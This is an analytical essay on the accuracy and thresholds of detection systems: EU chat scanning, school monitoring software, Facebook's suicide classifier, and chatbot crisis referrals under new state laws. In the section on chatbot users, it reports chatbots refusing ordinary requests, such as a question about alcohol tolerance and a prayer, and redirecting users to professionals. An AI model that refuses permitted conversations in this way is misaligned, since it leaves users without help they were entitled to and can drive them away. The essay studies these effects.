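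EU member governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants searches aimed at particular users, approved by a judge and limited to known material, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Parliament would make these searches compulsory, so the two sides disagree mainly about whom to search and what to search for.

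Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on December 2 that important points in the talks were still open and the final session was due on December 8. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but the German Bar Association warned that a new proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would remove explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

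### The case for scanning

Police and child-protection groups argue that many abused children would remain unknown without these reports. The German government told the Bundestag that a considerable share of solved cases already depends on them. Münch said 75% of leads allow the BKA to identify a suspect. In its first report, the European Commission counted thousands of identified children, more than 2,000 convictions, and millions of images and videos removed from circulation. Each removal matters to the person shown, who may otherwise have to live with strangers sharing the material.

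It is difficult to tell how many of those children scanning helped to find. Germany reported about 19,000 child victims a year, but that number includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC's reports. In 2024 it received 18,276 reports and counted six children. The European Commission rejects any test of proportionality based on the number of children rescued, because abuse does such serious damage to a child's life. That is a fair objection to requiring a minimum number of rescues, but it is still necessary to know whether another method would find more children with the same staff.

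Supporters also want the law to cover more than known files. An article on the negotiations, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), cites a diplomatic cable from November in which at least nine member states favored voluntary scanning for known material, new material and grooming. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. A coalition of children's organizations, quoted by the network Eurochild, has called for a permanent legal basis that covers grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports about the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024.

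Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. Matching can find only images that an analyst has already seen, and the abuse in them may have ended years ago. A new image may show a child who is still being abused, and a flag for grooming may arrive before any abuse occurs. Detecting new images and grooming could therefore help children most, but it also produces the most errors.

### Wilde's proposal

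Wilde argues that the EU's draft law treats two separate problems as one. The first is whom to scan. Scanning everyone lowers the base rate and so produces many false alarms, though better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce them. The second is what to look for. Developers can test software that matches files against a list of known ones, but Wilde writes that there is "no answer sheet" for material nobody has seen before. The draft nevertheless uses the same wording, "sufficiently reliable", for technologies that detect known files, new files and grooming. Wilde wants the law to separate the two forms of detection and to require a credible validation plan before anyone deploys software that looks for new material.

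In internal research by Hartmann's unit on files that police had already seized, classifiers wrongly flagged 5–7% of harmless files, including pictures of flowers. The developers of these research systems had accepted more false alarms in order to miss less evidence, which is reasonable when officers are searching a suspect's hard drive. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a scan of Microsoft's 11.7 billion files would have flagged about 585 million harmless ones.

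Wilde also makes a stronger but less convincing theoretical claim, that nobody can establish the accuracy of a detector for new material beforehand, even in principle. Wilde infers this from 1953 work on undiscovered species by the statistician I. J. Good, who built on Alan Turing's ideas. A sample lets researchers estimate what share of a population belongs to unseen species, but not identify those species.

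Developers can, however, keep some confirmed images out of the training data and use them to test whether the classifier detects images that are new to it. Once a system is running, reviewers can measure its precision by checking what it flags, as Yubo's reviewers do. Recall is harder to measure. If one file in 366,000 is CSAM, reviewers would have to open hundreds of thousands of private files to find a single case, and far more to find one that the classifier had missed. Test images also come from offenders who were caught, and other offenders may behave differently. These are good reasons to demand a validation plan, but they don't show that validation is impossible.

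In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a company to use a particular technology against terrorism or child abuse content only if Ofcom or another approved body has accredited that technology against minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) includes a template for accreditation applications. None of the American chatbot laws requires an operator to show that its classifier works before relying on it.

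### School monitoring software

For years, American schools have used software that looks for signs of suicide and violence in students' writing. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, scans what students write and store in their school accounts. When the software flags something, the company's reviewers look at it and decide whether to alert the school. In urgent cases they phone the school, and they may contact the police if nobody answers. A March 2025 investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that Gaggle monitored about six million students in some 1,500 school districts.

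The best figures on Gaggle's errors come from Lawrence, Kansas. Using the school district's records, the Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School staff judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. Precision was therefore a little over one-third, even though Gaggle has people review flags before they reach a school. This is higher than the 12.5% calculated earlier for a classifier working alone on ChatGPT's users, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Gaggle also looks for violence, drugs and sexual content.

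School employees decide which alerts are "non-issues", so the label has some of the same problems as the German police figure. A counselor might dismiss an alert about an essay on depression when the student really was depressed, or label a correct alert a non-issue because the school already knew about the problem. In one case, Gaggle was clearly wrong to flag photography students' work for nudity. The students had to show staff their own copies because the software had removed the pictures from their accounts.

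The consequences of an alert varied widely. Some students talked with a counselor, and school staff have credited the software with helping them reach children in serious distress. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to the Associated Press. The count does not show how many of the 72 students were in danger, or what would have happened to them otherwise.

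Nobody has measured how many suicidal students the software misses. A district would need to assess students the software had not flagged and compare the results. The March investigation found no independent research showing that such monitoring reduces suicide or violence. Schools are better placed than chatbot operators to find out, since they know every student's name and see most students each day.

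### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook built the closest predecessor to the systems that the new state laws require. It began testing a classifier for suicidal posts in the United States in 2017 and extended it to most other countries that November, excluding the EU. The software scored both the text of posts and the comments beneath them, because a friend's comment such as "Are you OK?" may reflect a concern that the post alone does not reveal. Facebook's engineers had to train it not to flag jokes, such as posts saying that homework made the writer want to die.

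Trained employees reviewed what the classifier flagged. They could close the case, show the user advice and hotline numbers, or ask emergency services to check on the person. In November 2017 the company announced that its proactive detection had led to more than 100 such checks in a month. A year later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous 12 months.

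That is roughly ten people a day among more than two billion users, and it counts only the last step of the process. Facebook does not appear to have published how many posts the classifier flagged, how many its reviewers rejected or how many suicidal users it missed. In 2019 the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous criticized this lack of transparency in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and argued that an intervention affecting so many people's health needed the same scrutiny as medical research. Outsiders cannot calculate even the precision of the police checks, let alone tell whether they saved lives, without knowing how many of the 3,500 were in danger when help arrived.

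## Setting the threshold by what a flag triggers

Facebook's reviewers could respond to a flag by showing the user a hotline number or by sending emergency services. A person who didn't need the hotline number loses a few seconds, but an unnecessary emergency visit can do far more harm. An operator that uses one threshold for both responses will therefore set it badly for at least one.

### The rule

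Suppose a classifier estimates the probability, *p*, that a user is a case. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the user is a case, and *C* the cost of acting if the user is not, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms in p to one side gives the threshold:

p ≥ C ÷ (B + C)

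Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the operator doesn't have to assign a monetary value to a life. It has to decide how many people it would bother needlessly in order to reach one person at risk. If the answer is 99, B is 99 times C, and the operator should act whenever the probability is at least 1%.

The rule works only with well-calibrated probabilities. An operator cannot treat a raw classifier score of 0.8 as an 80% chance.

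This threshold applies to each person's probability, whereas precision is an average over everyone flagged. In the example of 100,000 users, the 1,141 flagged users have an average probability of 12.5%, but those with the lowest scores might have a probability of 1% or less. An operator that lowered its threshold until precision fell to C ÷ (B + C) would flag too many people, because flagging the last ones added would, on average, do more harm than good.

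If a classifier outputs only yes or no, the operator has just two probabilities to work with, 12.5% for flagged users and about 0.008% for the rest. The operator should act on the flags if C ÷ (B + C) lies between those figures. If the ratio is above 12.5%, the operator should ignore the flags, and if it is below 0.008%, the operator should act on every user.

### A ladder of responses

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes increasingly strong responses. ChatGPT shifts to supportive language when a user writes about self-harm, and refers anyone who expresses suicidal intent to a hotline. A small team reads conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm other people. In August 2025 the company was also preparing parental controls and considering whether ChatGPT could, in severe cases, contact someone the user had chosen in advance.

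The next table applies the rule to four such responses. The numbers in the second column are invented, and readers may disagree with them, but any plausible numbers would give the four responses very different thresholds.

| Response | Needless responses worth accepting to reach one case | Threshold | Who gets it in the example of 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler replies | 19,999 | 0.005% | Everyone |
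| Crisis referral | 199 | 0.5% | Flagged users |
| Human review | 49 | 2% | Flagged users |
| Contacting a parent or trusted person | 4 | 20% | Nobody, without further evidence |

Even users the classifier did not flag have a 0.008% risk, which is above the threshold for gentler replies. The operator should therefore have the chatbot reply gently to everyone and use the classifier only for other decisions.

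Human review is an unusual response to a flag because it does nothing for the user directly. It gives the operator information it needs before taking more serious action. It also takes up reviewers' time and intrudes on the privacy of the people whose conversations they read.

Contacting someone else has the widest range of possible results. A parent may be able to sit with a child all night, which no hotline can do, but may also be the reason the child is in distress. In that case B could be negative, and no probability would be high enough to justify the call. If the user picked the contact beforehand, a mistake does less harm and the threshold can be lower. Seyedsalehi and Fazel similarly say that a doctor might set a higher risk threshold for admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home, but a chatbot operator seldom knows who is at home with the user.

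The benefit of each step is what it adds to the steps before it. If a user has already seen the hotline number, the benefit of calling their sister is only what the call achieves beyond that.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend comparing such policies by *net benefit*, which is the number of right flags minus C ÷ B times the number of wrong ones. For a crisis referral at the table's ratio, the classifier's net benefit is 142 − 999 ÷ 199, or about 137 cases. Showing the referral to everyone would give 150 − 99,850 ÷ 199, or about −352. For contacting a parent, the same software with the same error rates has a net benefit of 142 − 999 ÷ 4, or about −108, so acting on its flags would be worse than having no classifier.

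### When follow-up calls and therapy pay for themselves

The best-known attempt to put real values into this kind of calculation is *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021), the economic analysis that Seyedsalehi and Fazel cited in defense of low precision. The researchers modeled American adults with a primary care doctor and asked how accurate a prediction would have to be for acting on it to be worth the money. They counted a program as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health or the equivalent).

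The study compared two responses to a flag. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls cost $96 a year per patient and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, while cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. Every flagged patient also needed a $76 assessment.

At a specificity of 95%, the safety plan and calls became cost-effective once recall reached 17%, which corresponds to a precision of 0.8% for suicide attempts. Therapy needed a recall of 36% and a precision of 1.7%. The reported precision of some existing models was already 2–6% for attempts at that specificity. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for the 17% figure was 7% to 37%. They also depend on how much society will pay. At $50,000 per life-year, the calls would need a recall of at least 57%.

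The threshold rule nearly reproduces both precision figures. The values in this table come from the study's inputs, except for the value of preventing one attempt, about $130,000, which is the figure that best fits the published results.

| | Safety plan and calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per flagged patient | $171 | $1,054 |
| Attempts prevented, allowing for patients who decline | 17% | 48% |
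| Value to a patient who would otherwise attempt suicide | $22,000 | $62,000 |
| Cost ÷ value | 0.8% | 1.7% |

(The cost falls on every flagged patient, case or not, so the value in the third row is B + C.)

The thresholds are low because a phone call costs far less than an attempt. Therapy helps about three times as much as the calls but costs six times as much, so a flag that triggers therapy needs about twice the precision.

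Doubling or halving the rate of suicide attempts in the population barely changed the required precision. Halving the effect of treatment doubled the required precision, to 1.6% for the calls and 3.4% for therapy, because the same money then bought half the benefit. If a response does not work at all, B + C is no larger than the cost of the response, so the program would not be worthwhile even with perfect precision.

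Ross and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Most of their evidence on treatment came from people who had sought help at emergency departments, often after an attempt, and nobody yet knew whether the same treatments would help outpatients whom a health system had approached first. They recommended pilot programs and advised against a large-scale rollout until results were available from a trial then under way.

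Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, in *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, randomly assigned 18,882 patients at four American health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care, an offer of care management or an offer of online skills training. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), offering care management did not reduce self-harm compared with usual care, and offering skills training increased it.

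Neither program exactly matched the responses Ross and colleagues modeled, so the trial doesn't refute their figures. But it does show that an inexpensive response that sounds obviously helpful may have no effect, or a harmful one. The trial team wrote, as quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk". That seems right, because the problem was the response to the patients, who had been identified accurately enough by reporting suicidal thoughts themselves.

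The thresholds of 0.8% and 1.7% also don't transfer directly to chatbots. That study counted patients who would attempt suicide, while most of the state laws cover users who express suicidal thoughts, only some of whom will make an attempt. More importantly, the laws mostly require an on-screen notice, a much weaker response than four phone calls.

### Do crisis referrals on a screen help?

A crisis referral can help only if the user sees it, contacts the service because of it, and benefits from the contact. The evidence is strongest for the last step. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research, which found that hotlines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call after being shown a number out of context.

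Search engines have displayed hotline notices since about 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined suicide-related searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be chance. The notices were not linked to more searches for suicide methods. Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to search behavior is small. But they could not observe phone calls, and people can dial the number shown without clicking on the notice.

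*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) counted calls from an advertisement for the American suicide hotline, which appeared beside searches for terms such as "kill myself" for 16 days in 2019. Google displayed it 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, or one call for every 163 displays, at a cost of $13.57 per call. The study also cites reports that search engines' own hotline banners had raised calls by 10% in some instances, and warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a banner.

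If chatbot notices prompted calls at the same rate as that advertisement, ChatGPT's 1.1 million correct flags a week in the earlier example would produce about 7,000 calls. That is still a lot of people, though less than 1% of those flagged. The true figure could be higher, because some of the searchers who saw the advertisement were presumably not suicidal, or lower, because many callers would have found the phone number anyway.

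Two randomized trials tested whether a better message would persuade more people to contact a crisis service. In both, users were asked why they might not want to contact one and then received a response to that particular worry.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app, whom its system had flagged as in crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services Koko listed. An added message was associated with a 23% increase in reported use of crisis services some hours later. However, only 41% of users answered the follow-up questions, and Morris co-founded Koko.

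A later Dutch trial did not find the same effect on behavior. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*) recruited people who had scored high on an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the national helpline. Of those who saw a tailored message, 33.1% used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who saw the standard advice. The tailored message did make people rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later.

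The standard advice did surprisingly well in that trial. At the end, people chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of each group pressed "helpline". Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the helpline's contact page. Volunteers who finish a study are not typical, but the result suggests that an operator might gain more from a prominent button than from better wording.

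Unlike a banner, a chatbot can also respond when a user declines the referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply, even though a third of the scripts opened with only a passive wish to be dead. For openings this clear, the basic duty in the state laws now requires little that the models don't already do.

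The scripted user then refused help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending it through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it, although both randomized trials were based on that question.

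Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had changed subject, whereas the Claude models asked in nearly every reply to a user's refusal. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help, so more persistence is not necessarily better. Ajmani and colleagues' survey of 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis suggests that refusals are likely to be common, since many had turned to a chatbot because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening someone they knew.

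B for a crisis referral is therefore small, positive and very uncertain. A low threshold is still reasonable because C is also small, but that doesn't mean that every correct flag helps someone.

### Adding human reviewers

Responses stronger than a crisis referral need higher precision than a classifier alone is likely to reach, so operators usually have people check the flags. Suppose reviewers check all 1,141 flagged users in the example, recognizing 90% of cases and correctly dismissing 98% of non-cases.

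| | Cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 142 | 999 | 1,141 |
| Confirmed | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Dismissed | 14 | 979 | 993 |

Precision rises from 12.5% to about 86%, enough to justify contacting a trusted person under the ratios used earlier. Overall recall is 95% × 90%, or about 86%. The reviewers dismiss 14 people who are at risk, in addition to the eight the classifier missed. The operator should therefore show the crisis referral as soon as the classifier flags someone, and use the reviewers only to decide on further action.

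At 800 million weekly users, 1,141 reviews per 100,000 users comes to about nine million reviews a week. If each took five minutes, the operator would need about 19,000 people reviewing conversations for 40 hours a week. They would spend seven-eighths of that time reading the private conversations of people who were not at risk.

If a stricter threshold for review could give the classifier a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the reviewers would see 220 users instead of 1,141 and confirm 108 cases instead of 128. Whether finding the other 20 cases is worth 921 more reviews depends on what the operator does after confirming a case.

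The 86% precision also relies on the probably false assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, so that the 999 false alarms are no harder to dismiss than any other harmless conversation. The classifier has already filtered out the easy cases, leaving dark jokes, novels and messages from people who are miserable but not suicidal, which confuse human readers too. If reviewers correctly dismissed only 80% of these false alarms, they would confirm 200 of them and precision would fall to 39%. Evidence from Lawrence, Kansas, is consistent with this, since school staff there dismissed most of the alerts that Gaggle's own reviewers had passed.

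Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention "alarm fatigue", in which people who receive many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. If seven of every eight conversations a reviewer sees are false alarms, the reviewer may start to dismiss the eighth too. If the reviewers' recall fell from 90% to 70%, the system's overall recall would drop to about 67%. Using a second AI model as the reviewer would avoid fatigue and most of the staffing cost, but two models trained on similar text are likely to misread the same messages.

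Koko's system, for example, flagged a post automatically when its classifier was more than 95% confident that the post showed a crisis. Otherwise three trained moderators judged the post independently, on average within 77 seconds. The app then checked with the flagged users, and about 18% replied that they were not in crisis and another 17% that they had been writing about someone else.

Jaroszewski and colleagues had expected only about 9.5% of the flags to be wrong, based on a test set. Judging by the published figures, roughly one post in six in that set indicated a crisis. Crises were probably rarer among the app's ordinary posts, which would explain some of the gap. Some users may also have denied a real crisis. Among those who called the flag a mistake and answered the follow-up, 41% said they had since used a crisis service.

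Asking the user costs much less than paying a team of reviewers and reveals nothing to a stranger. A denial doesn't prove the flag wrong, but an operator could reasonably treat it as evidence against the flag and avoid the more intrusive responses unless other signs remain.

### How liability moves the threshold

An operator that sets its own threshold will weigh its own costs and benefits, which depend partly on the law. California's SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. In New York, Mitrani notes, penalties can reach $15,000 a day. Neither law penalizes an operator for showing a notice to the wrong person.

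Suppose each miss costs an operator $1,000 and each false alarm costs one cent. The operator's threshold is then 0.01 ÷ 1,000.01, or about 0.001%. This is far below the base rate of 0.15% and also below the 0.008% risk among users the classifier did not flag, so the operator does best by showing the notice to everyone.

If the operator also had to count $5 for the annoyance or distress of each wrongly flagged user, the threshold would rise to about 0.5%, and the classifier would be worth using again. The table gives the weekly cost for 100,000 users.

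| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 1 cent per false alarm | Cost at $5 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show nobody the notice | 150 | 0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Show it to flagged users | 8 | 999 | $8,010 | $12,995 |
| Show it to everyone | 0 | 99,850 | $999 | $499,250 |

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. Here it changes the best policy from a notice for about 1% of users to a notice for all of them.

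Real incentives are more complicated than this. A single miss may not break the law. New York's law requires a protocol "to take reasonable efforts" at detection, and an operator with a good protocol will still miss people. California's law can be read as making each missed notice a violation, or only the lack of a protocol. A permanent notice at the bottom of every screen might not satisfy New York's law, which requires detection as well as a referral. An operator there would be more likely to run a classifier with an extremely low threshold.

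Most misses will also never reach a court, because the user would have to learn of the failure and show that it injured them. If one miss in 1,000 led to a $1,000 award, the average miss would cost $1 and the operator's threshold would be about 1%. California's statutory damages would then lead the operator to show notices too rarely, by the standard of the $5 calculation.

Lawsuits over deaths could easily cost operators more than those awards. SB 243's duties add to those under other laws, so a family can still sue for negligence or wrongful death. If one miss in 100,000 led to a $10 million judgment, the average miss would cost $100, and the threshold would fall to 0.01%, below the base rate again. The threat of such cases probably influences operators more than the $1,000 does. In the August 2025 post, which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases", OpenAI wrote that its classifiers had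 sometimes underestimated how severe content was and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

Defenders of the laws can reply that operators already have a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, because people leave a product that keeps treating them as suicidal. If a user is worth $50 to the operator and one in ten wrongly flagged users leaves, the operator bears the whole $5 cost of the average false alarm. If only one in 1,000 leaves, it bears five cents, and its threshold remains well below the base rate. Only operators can measure how many leave. Reputation matters too, but newspapers are more likely to report a death than an unwanted notice.

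There is a little evidence that operators hold back. Nepal and colleagues found that persistence fell by about half between consecutive versions in both of the OpenAI model lines they tested, which would be strange if the company's only aim were to show as many referrals as possible. They could not explain the change, and they tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add. The change also fits the incentives quite well, because the laws clearly require a first referral, which every chatbot gave, but in most states include little about users who decline it.

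### Drafting remedies

Legislators could correct these incentives by giving operators a safe harbor, by grading the duty according to risk, or by limiting false alarms directly.

A safe harbor, which SB 243 lacks, would protect an operator from liability for an individual miss if its system met a published standard. It would remove the reason to flag everyone just in case, but only if the standard covered false alarms as well as misses.

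Bereaved families have good reason to object that an operator could ignore an unmistakable plea for help and point to its certificate. A legislature could address this by withdrawing the certificate's protection when an operator knew of a specific danger and did nothing. The cost of proof is harder to avoid, because OpenAI can afford to test a classifier on thousands of carefully labeled users but a company with ten employees perhaps cannot.

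Legislators could write this ladder of responses into law as graded duties. The statute might require a notice whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, a human review when the signs are severe or repeated, and contact with another person only after a review or with the user's earlier consent. Oregon and Georgia have partly done this with their rules on continuing warning signs. One advantage is that the law need not specify a probability.

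The weakness of grading messages by severity is that people find severity hard to judge. The trainees in Lyu and colleagues' study agreed less often on a message's exact severity than on whether the reply needed a crisis resource. A law with two or three grades of severity would be easier to follow than one with six.

A limit on false alarms would deal with the externality most directly, but its effect would depend heavily on how it was worded. A law could require, for example, that at least half of all flags be right. With a recall of 95%, a mental health chatbot with a base rate of 1% would need a specificity of about 99% to comply, while a general assistant with a base rate of 0.15% would need 99.86%. If the assistant's classifier fell short of that, it could comply only by raising its threshold and missing more people. A cap on the share of harmless users flagged would treat the two products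 alike, because that share does not depend on the base rate.

Any such cap also needs a minimum recall, and the cap should vary with the response to a flag. A cap of 1% of harmless users a week might be tolerable if a flag only triggers a hotline notice, though on ChatGPT it would still allow eight million wrong notices. If a flag led to contacting a parent, the two-stage system above would wrongly select about 0.02% of harmless users, which would mean contacting about 160,000 families a week at ChatGPT's scale.

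## What wrong flags cost users

The last calculation used an invented cost of $5 per false alarm, and no single figure could be right for everyone. A needless hotline notice may briefly irritate a novelist. The same notice may lead someone who once spent a week in a psychiatric hospital against their will never to mention suicide to a chatbot again. If a false alarm leads to something stronger than a notice, the person can lose wages, housing and possibly their life.

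### Why patients hide suicidal thoughts

Most of the evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts comes from medicine. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two online samples of 2,011 and 2,499 people. Among those who had been suicidal, 37.8% of the first sample and 37.0% of the second had kept it from their clinician. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites studies in which 39% of suicidal young people and 51.5% of adult inpatients had not disclosed suicidal thoughts.

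The online survey also asked people why they had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault. More than 70% in each sample said they were embarrassed, and more than half did not want a clinician to judge or lecture them. People should worry less about both with a chatbot. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. People evidently tell software things they won't tell a person, but they may stop if they think the software will pass them on.

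Many patients also fear what will happen if they disclose their problems. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, and 70% cited fear. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, found that the most prominent reason was to avoid hospitalization, and that some people regretted having been honest. In *Non-disclosing youth*, about a quarter of the sample (133 young people) worried that a mental health professional would not keep the information confidential.

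Some patients disclose only part of the truth. One woman interviewed for *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist that she had thought about suicide but not that she was close to acting. Another played down her thoughts of self-harm because she feared being committed. If a law requires stronger responses to more serious risks, users have a reason to hide the details that show how serious their risk is.

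But hiding explains only some of the cases that screening misses. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* examined patients who denied suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. According to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM, some of the 26 people interviewed feared an overreaction, such as a clinician immediately suggesting hospitalization. Others became suicidal later, under the influence of alcohol or drugs, so they had nothing to disclose when they answered the questionnaire.

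### How chatbot users react

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from a small study. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had encountered a refusal. They then interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. They counted a redirection to another topic as a refusal, and many of the refusals ended with advice to seek professional help.

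One user remarked that a single drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side, and he wasn't sure what would happen to the information. Another user was discussing a prayer when she got a message that the chatbot could not break curses. She later switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

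A third user felt ashamed the first time a guardrail stopped her. She also worried that calling 988 could bring the police. She came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle ones because the blunt ones made it obvious that something she had said was "tripping the system". A user also needs to know this to reword a message, though she did not say she had done so.

One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. Tang and colleagues also asked their survey participants to rate the psychological effect of several refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. That is a fairly good result, considering that the refusals came mostly from online complaints.

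Larger collections of complaints provide less evidence about crisis notices. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed about 57,000 posts from a campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One theme was anger about safety mechanisms and rerouting, in which the operator sends a conversation to a different model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who complained that safety updates were blocking conversations the user had had "safely for months". These posts show that some people dislike such measures, but not how many people do or whether they disclosed less afterwards.

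*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the distress of a sudden refusal "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that it could leave a person in crisis more isolated. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how often such harm occurs.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay.

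Most of these people had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, and most who received one approved of it. (The paper gives approval figures of both 72–87% and 97.9%.) But people who received such suggestions were no more likely to report contacting a professional. A suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person, although people with supportive friends may have received that suggestion more often.

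The survey also asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. Three offered resources or a handoff to a person, and three continued the conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues calculated a preference score from −3 to +3, where positive scores indicate a preference for resources or a handoff. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with suicidal thoughts +0.54, and those with at least two signs of risk +0.07.

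The people at highest risk were therefore indifferent on average, rather than opposed. They may also have disagreed with one another, as the full sample did, where 21.8% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. The survey may understate opposition because it could not include anyone who had stopped using chatbots more than a year earlier because of a bad experience.

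### How more flags can mean fewer detections

If flags lead people to stay silent, a classifier's measured performance can improve while the operator finds fewer people in danger. In an invented example, 150 of an operator's 100,000 users are thinking seriously about suicide in a given week, and at first all of them say so. The operator then lowers its threshold for flagging, and 30 of the 150 stop mentioning their thoughts.

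| | High threshold | Low threshold, after 30 people fall silent |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 150 | 150 |
| People at risk who disclose it | 150 | 120 |
| Recall among those who disclose | 80% | 95% |
| People detected | 120 | 114 |
| Share of all people at risk detected | 80% | 76% |
| False alarms | 100 | 999 |

The operator could truthfully report that recall had risen from 80% to 95% and that the number of users expressing suicidal thoughts had fallen by a fifth. A regulator might take both as good news. Most of the state laws define a case by what the user expresses, so the 30 people who stayed silent would not count as misses.

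The change lowers overall detection once the share who fall silent exceeds about 16% (1 − 80 ÷ 95). Whether that many people would stop disclosing is unknown, but many would have received a false alarm before they ever became suicidal. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless users each week and its errors are independent, 41% of them will receive at least one wrong notice in a year. At 0.1% a week, 5% will. Real errors cluster on the same people, which would lower both figures.

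If earlier false alarms were the only deterrent, about two in five people who had been wrongly flagged would have to hide a later crisis to cancel out the gain in recall. That share seems high if the false alarm only showed them a phone number, but less so if it led to a call to the user's mother. Correct flags can also deter people, as when a user asks a chatbot for privacy and it contacts someone anyway.

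Users may also keep disclosing, but in language the classifier does not recognize. Recall among people who disclose would then fall, and the operator would notice only if its reviewers understood the new wording. The people most in need of help may be the most likely to avoid detection. Nepal and colleagues cite research on "help negation", in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help.

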